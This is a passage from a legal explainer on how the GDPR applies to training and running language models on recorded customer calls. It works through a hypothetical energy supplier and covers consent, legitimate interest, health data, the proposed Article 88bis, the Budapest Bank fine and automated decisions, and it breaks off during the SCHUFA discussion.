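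On the other side, the customer who explained that she had lost her job was asking for more time to pay, and did not expect the supplier to train a model on what she said. The agent is affected too, because the supplier would use her best answers to build a tool that may take over part of her work. CNIL treats fine-tuning as development, with the same obligations as building a model from scratch, so the supplier cannot present it as a minor adjustment to existing software.

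The supplier's case is therefore strongest if it uses only calls about routine matters, such as tariffs and meter readings, and leaves out those about hardship and illness. Filtering will miss some calls. If one call in a hundred mentions an illness, the 30,000 recordings include 300 such calls, and a filter that catches 95% of them leaves 15. Even if training is compatible with the original purpose, Article 9 still requires a separate exception for health data. For data scraped from the web, CNIL does not regard small, unintended remnants of sensitive data as unlawful if the company has tried to exclude such data and deletes any it discovers. The supplier might ask for the same tolerance, but its case is weaker than a web scraper's because it can check its own calls before training.

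Selling a general model fails on almost every factor. The supplier would turn conversations about household bills into a product for unrelated companies, and its customers would gain nothing from it. Selling the recordings to a model developer would be no easier to justify. CNIL expects a company that passes on data to carry out the compatibility test itself, and the recipient to check that the dataset is not manifestly unlawful. For either plan, the supplier would need consent, or new recordings made after it had announced the purpose and found a valid legal basis.

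### Can training count as research or statistics?

Article 5(1)(b) treats further processing for scientific research or statistical purposes as compatible with the original purpose if the company applies the safeguards in Article 89, such as pseudonymisation. Such a company does not have to assess the five compatibility factors in Article 6(4).

CNIL does not regard training as a statistical purpose, despite the argument that the finished weights resemble an aggregate because they combine small adjustments from thousands of conversations. In its view, a statistical purpose means producing aggregated, anonymous figures for their own sake, whereas machine learning uses statistical techniques to build a tool. On this view, a supplier produces statistics if it counts how many callers complained about doubled bills in January and publishes the number, but not if it uses the calls to build an assistant.

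CNIL's definition may be too narrow because it excludes figures that a company uses for any later decision, even a collective one. A complaint count used to plan staffing would not qualify. Recital 162 of the GDPR excludes only use in decisions about particular people. But the recital also requires that the result not be personal data, which is difficult to guarantee for a language model, and a service assistant is meant to deal with individual customers.

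The research argument is stronger. Recital 159 calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded research. CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025) accepts that private research can qualify if its purpose is not solely commercial. The EDPB's draft guidelines on scientific research, published in April 2026, cover companies as well as universities. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines*, controllers have to show that their work is genuinely scientific against six factors, including a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiability and independence.

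If the supplier worked with a university to study why speech recognisers make errors with regional accents, published the method and let others check the results, it would have a good claim to the exception. Building an assistant privately to shorten telephone queues would not qualify merely because the technology is new and the product team runs experiments.

If adopted, the Digital Omnibus would put a definition of scientific research into the GDPR for the first time (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* argues that the definition should depend on the nature and methods of the work, not on its expected contribution to innovation. Under that definition, a supplier could gain little by describing its assistant as innovative.

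A company might also train a model as research and later put it to commercial use. CNIL sees no difficulty if the model has not stored personal data. If it has, the commercial use must be compatible with the research and meet all the ordinary rules, rather than the relaxed rules for research.

### Does a compatible use need its own legal basis?

The GDPR is unclear on whether reusing recordings for a compatible purpose needs its own legal basis. Recital 50 says that compatible processing requires no legal basis "separate from that which allowed the collection". Read literally, this would let a supplier that validly recorded calls on the basis of legitimate interest train a model on them without another basis, provided that training is a compatible purpose. CNIL disagrees and requires a valid legal basis for the reuse even when the new purpose passes the compatibility test.

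CNIL's position is safer because in Digi the CJEU repeated that all processing must comply with the principles in Article 5 and satisfy one of the conditions in Article 6. The original basis may not fit the new use. An investment firm's legal obligation to record orders does not extend to training a model on them. A supplier that relies on contract to record a payment plan would find it hard to show that fine-tuning is necessary to carry out that plan, so it would probably turn to legitimate interest, which requires a separate balancing test.

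The Digital Omnibus could settle the legal basis for training a model without settling whether training is compatible with the original purpose of a recording. The campaign group noyb's *AI* (2026) warns that the Council's proposed article on AI and legitimate interest could let companies use almost anything they have collected over past decades, including old chats, without asking anyone. That would follow if the article also displaced purpose limitation. If it only supplied a legal basis, Article 5(1)(b) would remain in place, and a company with old recordings would still have to compare the purpose of training with the purpose for which it made them.

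### New consent for a new purpose

If a plan fails the compatibility test, the supplier can ask customers to consent to it. The request must name the new purpose, because Article 6(1)(a) requires consent to be for "one or more specific purposes". A customer who pressed 1 to let the supplier use her call for staff training has not consented to model training.

Reuse of recordings that rest on consent should be treated as needing new consent. If a supplier told callers that the choice was theirs and then used their recordings for something they had never considered, their original choice would mean little. Article 6(4) does not expressly rule out a compatibility test for data that a company first collected with consent, so a supplier might try to rely on that test instead of asking callers again.

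Asking callers for consent will reduce the dataset. If the supplier wrote to the 30,000 callers in its sample and 20% agreed, it would have 6,000 conversations. That could be enough to fine-tune an assistant on routine questions, though not to build a general model. In the consultation that CNIL summarised, civil-society groups argued that data from people who consent would suffice for training. The customer's consent covers only her own data, not the agent's or her father's.

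A developer that buys recordings and relies on the seller's consent must be able to prove that the customers gave it. CNIL does not accept as proof a contract clause in which the seller merely promises to obtain valid consent.

### Telling customers before training starts

Even if a new use is compatible with the original purpose, Article 13(3) of the GDPR requires a company to inform people before it starts. The notice must describe the new purpose and include any relevant details, such as how long the company will keep the data and what rights people have. For data that people supplied themselves, Article 13 makes an exception only where they already have this information, so a company can't skip the notice because writing to thousands of customers would be expensive.

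The supplier has an email or postal address for most of its customers, so it could email the notice or include it with the next bill. A revised privacy policy on its website would be a poor substitute, since someone who called months earlier has no reason to reread it. The notice might say: "We plan to use some calls recorded since April to train the software that helps our agents answer questions. We will remove names and account numbers first. You can tell us by 30 June to leave your calls out."

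The supplier should select the calls, send the notices and wait for replies before redacting the transcripts and training the model. If the data team first removes names and account numbers and deletes the key that links transcripts to customers, the supplier can no longer tell whom to notify or whose calls to leave out.

Article 14 imposes a similar duty to inform people who did not supply the data themselves, such as the father, but makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The supplier may not know his name or address, and searching for these details would mean collecting more data about him. Leaving out the passage about his illness would protect him better than a notice.

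A supplier that trains a model on customers' calls before informing them breaches Article 13, even if the new use is compatible with the original purpose. Informing customers does not make an incompatible use lawful. For example, a supplier that told every customer it was about to sell a general model trained on their calls would still need their consent.

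## Can training rest on legitimate interest, or does it need consent?

Training a language model on recorded calls can rest on legitimate interest, so it does not always need consent. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), final since 10 November 2026, describe legitimate interest as neither a last resort nor a basis to choose automatically because it seems less demanding. A company has to show that legitimate interest fits the particular use.

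The choice of legal basis determines what happens to the calls of customers who don't respond. If the energy supplier asks the 30,000 callers in its quality sample for consent and 20% agree, it can train on 6,000 calls. If it relies on legitimate interest and 5% opt out, it can train on 28,500. Most of the additional calls come from people who never answered, so the legal question is whether the supplier may use their calls without consent.

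### Consent on a service call

Consent must be specific, so the customer has to know what she is agreeing to. "May we use this call to improve our services?" could mean coaching an agent, counting complaints or fine-tuning a model. To be specific, the supplier could ask, "May we use a written copy of this call to train the software that drafts our agents' answers?" If the software vendor also wants the call for its own general model, the supplier needs to ask a second question and name the vendor. Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, consent is presumed not to be freely given if people cannot agree to different uses separately where that would be appropriate.

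Consent must also be freely given. Article 7(4) requires courts and regulators to take "utmost account" of whether a company makes a service conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need. The supplier can arrange a payment plan without training a model, so announcing that callers agree to training by staying on the line would not obtain valid consent. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the EU Court of Justice held that users must be able to refuse processing that the contract does not require and still use the service. A customer who fears losing her electricity is even less able to give up the service than a Facebook user.

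A customer who is asked for consent before the agent has decided on her payment plan may suspect that refusing will count against her. The supplier would do better to ask once the plan is in place and tell her that her answer will not affect it. If the supplier is already lawfully recording the call for coaching, it can mark the recording for model training only if she agrees.

The supplier must be able to prove that the customer consented. *Orange Romania*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2020, concerned contracts for telephone services in which sales staff had ticked the box recording the customer's consent to the storage of a copy of an identity document. Customers who refused had to say so in writing on an extra form. The Court held that a box ticked by the company's staff before the customer signed did not prove consent, and that the extra form could unduly restrict the freedom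 to refuse. A call-centre agent who clicks "customer agrees" creates the same problem unless the recording contains the customer's answer.

Even a well-designed consent request covers only the customer's own data. Regulators have long doubted that employees can freely refuse their employer, so a supplier that trains "only with consent" will usually still need another basis for using the agent's words. It will also have to remove what callers say about other people or justify keeping it. Consent is an awkward basis even for the customer's own data, because she can withdraw it at any time and the supplier cannot easily undo the changes training made to the model.

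### A commercial interest can be legitimate

A supplier can rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) only if it meets three conditions. It must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. Under the final guidelines, companies should assess and document all three conditions before processing starts.

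To meet the first condition, an interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real and present, according to the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models. One of the opinion's examples, developing a conversational agent to assist users, closely matches the supplier's plan. "Innovation through AI" would be too vague, and keeping calls for a model the supplier might build one day would be speculative.

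A commercial interest can count as a legitimate interest as long as it is not contrary to the law. This had been uncertain for some years until the Court of Justice decided *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (C-621/22) on 4 October 2024. In 2018 the Dutch tennis federation, KNLTB, had sold its members' contact details to two sponsors, a sports retailer and a lottery company, and the Dutch data-protection authority fined it €525,000. The Court rejected the authority's argument that only an interest laid down in law could be legitimate.

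This was only a limited gain for the federation. The Court pointed out that KNLTB could have told its members beforehand and asked them whether they wanted their data passed on. It also told the Dutch court to consider whether members could have expected the disclosure, and noted that passing their details to a gambling company might harm them. Under the judgment, the energy supplier can invoke its wish to cut costs, but it too has its customers' email addresses, which raises the question of why it shouldn't ask them first.

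Taken strictly, that argument would require every company that can reach its customers to get their consent, which cannot be quite right, because the GDPR lists legitimate interest and consent as separate bases of equal rank. The cases also differ, because a sponsor that advertises only to members who consent loses nothing it was entitled to, whereas a model trained only on customers who consent may work worse for everyone else. For example, if older callers rarely answer the supplier's email asking for consent, the assistant will learn little about how they describe a fault. The supplier would need evidence of such a gap, though.

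### How much data does training need?

The EDPB splits the necessity test into two parts: whether the processing will achieve the purpose, and whether the company could achieve it less intrusively. If a model without personal data would also serve the purpose, the board considers the use of personal data unnecessary. It also tells regulators to look closely at how much personal data is involved.

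A supplier can test this before it commits itself. Suppose it puts 500 typical questions to three versions of its assistant:

| Version | Correct answers out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| General model that looks up tariffs in a database | 410 |
| Same model, fine-tuned on 6,000 calls | 445 |
| Same model, fine-tuned on 30,000 calls | 448 |

Fine-tuning on 6,000 calls adds 35 correct answers. The other 24,000 calls add only three, so the supplier would find it very hard to justify using them.

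Whether the supplier needs even the first 6,000 depends on how good an alternative has to be. The EDPB asks whether less intrusive means would achieve the purpose "just as effectively", and on these figures the general model does not. But a footnote in the opinion quotes a stricter test from Advocate General Poiares Maduro in *Huber* (2008), under which the alternative need only perform adequately, even if it is less convenient. By that standard, 410 correct answers might be enough, in which case the supplier should not train on its recordings. Advocates general advise the Court but do not bind it, and the guidelines of November 2026 keep the "just as effectively" wording, so the supplier has the stronger argument for now. Its case will weaken as general models get better at answering such questions without fine-tuning.

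The supplier should also consider training on invented conversations. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping, published for consultation in July 2026, recommend that developers consider synthetic data before they collect anything, define precise criteria for what they collect, and filter or replace personal data afterwards. The guidelines cover data from outside sources, but these steps are easier for a company that knows its own archive. Experienced agents could write 500 model dialogues about tariffs and meter readings. Software could produce thousands more, but if it works from real transcripts, the supplier is still processing its customers' data.

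### Weighing the supplier's interest against the caller's

The third condition is a balancing test that depends on the facts of each case. The EDPB starts with people's interest in keeping control of their data, then looks at the nature of the data, the context and the possible consequences. It singles out financial data as highly private, even though Article 9 does not cover them. A call about arrears therefore weighs more heavily against the supplier than a call about opening hours. The number of people affected, their vulnerability and their relationship with the company also count.

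Benefits to the people concerned can count in the supplier's favour. Shorter queues and fewer wrong bills would help current customers, but someone who switched to another supplier last month gets nothing in return for her data. The board also tells regulators to consider separately the people whose data went into the model and those whose data it processes later. The main risk for a past caller is that the assistant repeats her details to a stranger, while a new caller is more likely to be harmed by a wrong answer.

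The opinion also warns that large-scale and indiscriminate data collection may lead people to censor themselves. The board is mainly concerned with public posts, but a similar effect on a service line could be dangerous. If customers come to believe that every call is used to train a model, some will stop explaining why they cannot pay, and the supplier may cut off the power without knowing that there is a dialysis machine in the house.

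Much of the balancing test depends on what customers could reasonably expect when they called. The EDPB's factors include whether the data were public, the relationship between the person and the company, the nature of the service, the context and source of the data, and the model's potential further uses. Some of these favour the supplier, because its customers deal with it directly, gave it the information themselves and know that it records calls. Others count against it, because the calls were never public and the customer rang about a bill. For models that learn while in use, the board also considers whether a person's data affect only her own service or change the product for all customers, as fine-tuning does.

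A notice helps show that people expected their data to be used for training, but the EDPB does not accept that informing them is enough by itself. A mention of training in the privacy policy does not establish that expectation either. A recorded announcement that names the software, played during the call, is better evidence of what a caller expected than a paragraph on the supplier's website.

The Court of Justice also expressed doubts in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. It did not rule out "product improvement" as a legitimate interest, but it doubted that this interest could override users' rights, because Meta's processing was extensive, affected users heavily and was not something they could reasonably expect. This doubt applies less strongly to an energy supplier, which holds far less data about each person than Meta does.

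### Safeguards that can tip the balance

If the balance seems to go against the company, it may add safeguards, which the EDPB calls mitigating measures. These count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so the supplier's Article 13 notice would not count. The table adapts measures from the EDPB's list to the energy supplier.

| The GDPR already requires | The supplier could add |
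| --- | --- |
| A notice about the new purpose | An email campaign and a published account of how it chose the calls |
| A right to object on grounds relating to the person's situation | An opt-out before training, with no reasons needed |
| Erasure on the grounds listed in Article 17 | Removal of a call from the training set whenever the customer asks |
| No more data than the purpose needs | Invented names and addresses in place of any real ones that remain |
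| Information on how to exercise rights | Several weeks between choosing the calls and training on them |
| Appropriate security | A form for reporting that the assistant has repeated someone's details |

The early opt-out is probably the most valuable of these, because a customer can use it while her call is still a separate file. It also partly addresses the argument from KNLTB, since the supplier does ask its customers, even if it treats silence as permission. But the opt-out adds little if customers have no realistic chance to use it, for example if they have three days to reply to an email sent in mid-August, when many are on holiday.

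With these measures, a supplier that fine-tunes its own assistant on a few thousand calls about tariffs and meter readings has a reasonable case for legitimate interest. The case weakens as the supplier adds calls about debt, keeps more data or lets the vendor use the resulting model. The EDPB leaves it to the national authority to judge each model, so a careful assessment reduces the supplier's risk but doesn't remove it.

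### Public posts and private messages

Two authorities have taken very different positions on training without consent, and the main reason appears to be the kind of data involved. In spring 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, sought an urgent injunction, which the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May 2025.

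The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and needed large amounts of data that it could not reliably anonymise in full. Drawing on the EDPB's opinion, it found that Meta's safeguards tipped the balance in Meta's favour. Meta would use only posts that search engines could find. It had announced the plan the year before, told users about it in its apps, and removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Users could object or make their posts private. The court made only a summary assessment in urgent proceedings, so its ruling does not settle how the GDPR applies, but it gives companies a list of measures that satisfied one senior court.

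The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) concerns email and direct messages. Some users connect AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for them, to their private accounts. Several global technology companies had planned to train models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from those accounts. The regulator called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and concluded that it does not comply with the GDPR. The companies committed not to do it.

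The regulator was especially concerned about the other people in the conversation. Someone who writes to a friend probably does not know that the friend has given an agent access to the mailbox. Meta's users could at least object or change a setting, but a sender who is unaware of the agent would not know to object.

### Are service calls private communications?

The statement does not mention customer calls, and there are good arguments on both sides about whether its reasoning extends to them. One argument for extending it is that a telephone call is a private communication in the ordinary sense. The customer spoke to one agent about her job and her father's health, and she had much less reason to expect wider use of what she said than someone who posts a holiday photograph publicly. Her father, like the friend in the mailbox example, has no idea that a company may train on information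 about him. The regulator also condemns training "based on private communications" in broad terms, with no exception for companies that take part in them.

The argument against treating service calls like mailboxes opened to an AI agent is that the supplier is a party to the call, and the customer meant it to hear and act on what she said. An AI agent gives an outside company access to correspondence between other people. A mailbox may also contain years of messages from doctors, lovers and lawyers, while a service call lasts a few minutes and mostly concerns an account. The supplier can warn callers before they speak and offer each of them an opt-out, whereas people who write to the owner of a mailbox get neither.

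On balance, the second argument is more convincing for routine calls that the supplier uses for its own assistant. The supplier may know what the customer said because it was a party to the call, but that does not by itself entitle it to use her words however it likes. Calls about hardship or about third parties are much more like private messages.

The supplier's software vendor is in a worse position if it wants to train its general model on the calls, because it is an outsider to the conversations between the supplier and its customers, much like the companies in the Irish statement. A vendor whose main European establishment is in Dublin would also answer to the regulator that issued that statement.

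The statement summarises the regulator's discussions with particular companies. It does not identify which GDPR provisions the training would breach, and no court has reviewed it. A supplier in another country could reasonably defend a different view before its own authority, though that authority will probably have read the statement.

### Illness, and debt caused by illness

A company cannot rely on legitimate interest alone to train on health data, because passing the balancing test does not lift the prohibition in Article 9. *Explaining special category data* (Rijo, 2026) describes this prohibition as applying by default. The exception for data that someone has "manifestly made public" may help a company that trains on public posts, but not one that trains on private calls. The exception for legal claims does not cover improving an assistant.

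That leaves explicit consent from the person the health data describes. A customer can consent to the use of details about her own illness if the supplier asks her expressly, but she normally cannot consent on her father's behalf to the use of details about his.

In conversations about debt, it is harder to tell where health data begin. "I am two months behind" is financial information outside Article 9, but adding "because of the chemotherapy" makes it health data. Less obvious cases include the remark "I have been in and out of hospital", or a code in the customer's file that marks her as entitled to protection from disconnection on medical grounds. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal sensitive information only by inference, such as a partner's name that could reveal someone's sexual orientation.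 By the same reasoning, the medical code is health data even if it names no disease.

A filter that searches transcripts for medical words will miss remarks such as "The machine that Dad needs at night", which contains no medical term. The supplier could instead leave out whole categories of call. If 8% of the 30,000 calls concern payment difficulties or protected customers, it would lose 2,400 calls and keep 27,600, far more than it needs to train the assistant. Some remarks about illness will remain in calls about other subjects, but many fewer.

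The drawback of this solution is that an assistant trained without hardship calls will handle them badly, and a bad answer can do the most harm to the customers who make these calls. The supplier should pass such calls to a human agent or train the assistant on hardship dialogues written by its staff.

Authorities disagree on how to treat sensitive data that filters miss. The Cologne court acknowledged that public posts might include such data but still refused the injunction. The Irish regulator told the technology companies that they may not train on special-category data unless they comply fully with the GDPR, and it got several of them to commit to not using such data. Neither approach gives a supplier a rule it can safely apply to the few calls its filters miss.

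### The Italian fine on OpenAI

A company also has to choose its legal basis before it starts training. In December 2024 the Italian data-protection authority announced a €15 million fine on OpenAI. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. Its other findings concerned transparency, the lack of age checks and OpenAI's failure to report a March 2023 data breach to the authority.

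OpenAI appealed, and in March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the decision. Opponents of AI training can therefore no longer rely on the fine as a precedent. But the annulment does not establish that legitimate interest covers training on conversations, and the GDPR itself requires controllers to identify a legal basis in advance.

### The proposed article on AI

The EU may soon amend the GDPR to state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems and models. The Commission proposed this as a new Article 88c in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. The proposal kept the balancing test and gave people an unconditional right to object. It also included an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data in AI development.

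The member states initially opposed Article 88c in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* (2026). The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had supported the article provided it came with safeguards. A draft of 21 May still left it out, which Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised. By October it was back as Article 88bis, and the Council adopted it as part of its negotiating position on 21 October.

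According to Cornelißen, the Council's version would apply safeguards and the Article 21 right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. The energy supplier's customers could then object to AI processing based on contract, which Article 21 does not currently cover. But this right to object would give them less than the Commission had proposed, because under Article 21 a person must normally object on grounds relating to her own situation.

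The Council also narrowed the exception for sensitive data. A presidency note published by the Council of the EU proposed limiting it to "incidental and residual" processing. In Cornelißen's account of the final position, companies may not collect such data deliberately and must delete any they find. If deletion is technically impossible, they must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The exception would help the supplier with the few remarks about illness that its filters miss. It would be little help to a supplier that deliberately left hardship calls in the training set, since the remarks in them would hardly be incidental.

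The campaign group noyb calls Article 88bis a "digital expropriation". It argues that companies' commercial interests would almost automatically prevail over people's rights, including those of people who have never been their customers. In its view, the references to safeguards add nothing because Articles 21 and 24 of the GDPR would apply anyway. It expects the largest American companies to gain most, since they hold the most data and capital.

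The first of these criticisms probably goes too far. Both Cornelißen and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, report that the article keeps Article 6 as the legal basis, and Article 6(1)(f) contains the balancing test. noyb's complaint that the Council added so little protection of its own is stronger. Courts and regulators might also treat an express mention of AI as a sign that the balance should normally favour the company, even if the test formally remains.

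Some governments also objected. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that a special rule for AI would break with the GDPR's principle of not regulating particular technologies.

Supporters' two main arguments are legal certainty and economic benefit. Many companies already train on the basis of legitimate interest, and they want a statute to confirm that they may, because that position so far rests mostly on an EDPB opinion and a few rulings. On the economic side, White quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, who expects the package as a whole to reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation. The marketing federation FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) likewise urged the Council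 not to put speed before competitiveness.

The argument from certainty is only partly convincing. Under the new article, the energy supplier would know that legitimate interest is available in principle, but it can already learn that from the EDPB's opinion. It would still have to work out whether its own 6,000 calls pass the balancing test.

Reports also conflict on how Germany voted. noyb writes that the position passed with German support, while Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. If Rudl is right, the vote is weak evidence of German views on AI training, because Germany's reported complaints concerned trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Germany had also pushed to exempt some companies from the GDPR altogether.

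### The timetable in Parliament

Article 88bis is not yet law. The part of the reform in force since July 2026 amended the AI Act, a separate EU law on AI systems, and did not change the GDPR. The Council and the European Parliament must both agree to the GDPR changes, and Parliament has not adopted a position.

According to *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, published by the European Parliament, the Parliament's committees for industry and for civil liberties share responsibility for the proposal. Their lead negotiators disagree strongly. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, says she will accept no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right EPP, wants real deregulation and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Stroebele Romero reports that in early October 2026 they were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

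Parliament aims to settle its position in February 2027. It can begin negotiations with the Council and the Commission only after that, and those negotiations may still change or remove any part of Article 88bis. If the energy supplier wants to start training in January 2027, it has to carry out the three-step test under the current GDPR.

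## What applies when a model transcribes, analyses or answers customer calls?

A company processes personal data whenever it runs a language model on a customer call, even if it never trains a model. Suppose the energy supplier sends a transcript to a model and gets back a summary for the customer's file, a score for her mood and a draft reply. These outputs serve different purposes, and the supplier needs a legal basis for each purpose. It also has to tell callers about all three, which it doesn't do by announcing that it records calls to train its staff.

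The reply is the easiest to justify, because the customer asked about her contract and the supplier has to answer. Legitimate interest will usually cover the written summary too. The supplier could answer without one, but agents have always made notes after calls, and the tool writes them faster. The *Handreichung KI Transkription* (2024), a paper on AI in call centres from the German telecoms association VATM, examines transcription and the summaries that often go with it under both the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. The mood score is much harder to defend under the three-step test for legitimate interest, since the supplier can explain a doubled bill without it. The transcript also mentions the father's dialysis machine, and Article 9 of the GDPR protects health data in a model's input as well as in a training set.

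### Budapest Bank

In the leading case on analysing calls, Hungary's data-protection authority, NAIH, fined Budapest Bank in 2022. The bank recorded all its customer service calls. According to NAIH's summary in the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), software analysed the new recordings every night, searched them for keywords and estimated the caller's emotional state. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) adds that the software detected silences and overlapping speech, and measured the speed, volume and tone of people's speech.

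The software then ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees used the list to mark which customers the bank should call back to find out what was wrong. The bank kept the results for 45 days along with the recordings, which staff could replay. It also used the software to assess its own agents, whose voices were on the same recordings.

NAIH learned of the practice during another procedure and opened an investigation on its own initiative in 2021. The bank had told callers nothing about the analysis. According to Lewis Silkin, it said that doing so would have made the introduction to each call too long. Customers could not object to the analysis because the system had no technical means of excluding anyone, and the bank knew this when it planned the processing. The bank also argued that the software stored no identifiable data, but NAIH rejected this because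 each call had a unique number that led back to a customer.

The bank acknowledged in its impact assessment that the analysis used AI and posed a high risk to people's fundamental rights. The assessment did nothing to reduce that risk. The safeguards it listed, informing people and giving them a right to object, did not exist in practice.

On 8 February 2022, NAIH found that the bank had infringed eleven provisions of the GDPR. It ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to continue the rest of the processing only if it complied with the GDPR. It also fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000), which was still the highest GDPR fine in Hungary in May 2026, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026). Liber and Bereczki (2025) report in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that a court later upheld the decision.

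Law firms differ on how much AI analysis of calls the decision allows. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* notes that NAIH did not declare such analysis unlawful in itself but hinted that only informed and freely given consent could support similar processing. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* reports that NAIH would accept AI that assesses emotions only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as the treatment of certain patients. The order suggests that a company may be able to rely on legitimate interest to search its calls for keywords if it informs callers and lets them object, but that in Hungary at least it should not expect that basis to cover guessing how they feel.

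### Faults a newer model would not cure

Budapest Bank used speech-analysis software that predated the widespread use of large language models. A bank that replaced it with a current model would get better summaries, but most of the faults lay in the bank's own practices, which a new model would not change. The table groups the infringed provisions with the facts they most plausibly concern.

| GDPR provisions | What went wrong at Budapest Bank | How a company could repeat it |
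| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles 5(1)(a) and 6(1) | The balancing test did not examine the effects on callers | Reusing the assessment it once wrote for recording calls |
| Articles 5(1)(b) and 6(4) | The notice mentioned quality and complaints, but the bank also wanted to retain customers | Adding "Is this customer likely to leave?" to the model's instructions |
| Articles 12(1) and 13 | Callers heard nothing about voice analysis | Announcing the recording but not the model |
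| Article 21(1) and (2) | Nobody could opt out | Sending every call to the model automatically |
| Articles 24(1) and 25(1) and (2) | Safeguards existed only on paper | Relying on a vendor's assurances without testing them |

A company that uses a language model is especially likely to start using its recorded calls for new purposes. Budapest Bank would have needed new software to look for something new in its calls, but the energy supplier's staff can do so across 100,000 transcripts by adding a sentence to the prompt, the model's written instructions. Summarising complaints may be compatible with the purpose of the recording, but picking out customers who sound desperate enough to accept a worse tariff is not. The supplier therefore needs to control who may change the prompt and, whenever someone does, check that its privacy notice and legal basis cover the new use.

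Companies also need to consider the right to object before the call. Budapest Bank had until nightfall to remove a recording, whereas a model that transcribes and scores a conversation live has finished by the time the customer hangs up. CMS note that an objection is useless once such brief processing is over. Letting callers press a key to object during the greeting solves this, provided the key switches off the analysis as well as the recording.

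According to Lewis Silkin, NAIH also treated the call-backs as direct marketing, because they were partly a way of keeping customers. Under Article 21(2) a person can object to direct marketing without giving reasons, and the company cannot override the objection by citing compelling grounds. If the energy supplier's model flags unhappy customers so that a sales team can offer them a discount, the supplier must stop doing so for anyone who objects.

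A newer model might at least improve on the software's accuracy. DLA Piper report that NAIH criticised how poorly it predicted emotions. But even fairly good software produces many false alarms when most callers are calm. Suppose that 5% of the supplier's 100,000 monthly callers are angry, and that a model recognises 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

- angry callers flagged: 5,000 × 0.80 = 4,000
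- other callers flagged: 95,000 × 0.10 = 9,500
- share of flagged callers who are angry: 4,000 ÷ 13,500, or about 30%

Seven in ten people on the list would be there by mistake. A polite call would take only a few minutes of their time, but if their file then contains the word "aggressive", the next agent may treat them that way. The supplier has to measure these error rates on its own calls, because a model that does well on test recordings may misclassify callers who have a regional accent, are on a poor line or talk loudly because they are hard of hearing.

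### When an impact assessment is necessary

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out a data-protection impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, particularly if the processing uses new technology. The article expressly requires an assessment for large-scale use of special-category data and for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that is used to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

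National authorities publish lists of further cases that require an impact assessment. The German list, LfD Niedersachsen's *Liste der Verarbeitungstätigkeiten, für die eine DSFA durchzuführen ist*, requires one for identifying people by biometric data if one other risk factor is present. The factors include vulnerable people, systematic monitoring, innovative technology and scoring. An energy supplier that introduced a new AI system to recognise its customers by voice would need an assessment on this test alone. The factors come from guidelines in which the European regulators suggest that processing with any two of them will usually need an assessment.

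Mood analysis clearly requires a data protection impact assessment, because it scores people, monitors every call and affects some callers who are ill or in debt. Transcribing a few thousand calls for coaching is a less clear case, but the supplier would be unwise to skip the assessment, because the technology is fairly new and some callers will mention an illness.

The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out measures against them. Budapest Bank failed on the last requirement. If the energy supplier identifies a risk that the model may misjudge a caller's mood, it must also say how it will reduce that risk. It could keep mood scores out of customers' files, delete them after a week and have someone listen to 200 flagged calls a month to see how often the model is wrong. If a high risk remains despite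 the measures, Article 36 requires the supplier to consult its supervisory authority before it starts the processing.

DLA Piper advises companies to test AI tools in stages, using non-personal data first and customers' data only once the tool works, and to stop and recalibrate a tool if its results are poor. The supplier could begin with calls acted out by its own staff. These would show whether the recogniser still transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", without any error affecting a customer's payment plan.

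### When a score becomes a decision

Article 22 protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of a payment plan probably meets these conditions, since it may lead to disconnection, but a summary in a customer's file does not.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having the model recommend and a person decide. The Court of Justice ruled out one version of this approach in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and passes the score to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase the entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights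 as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

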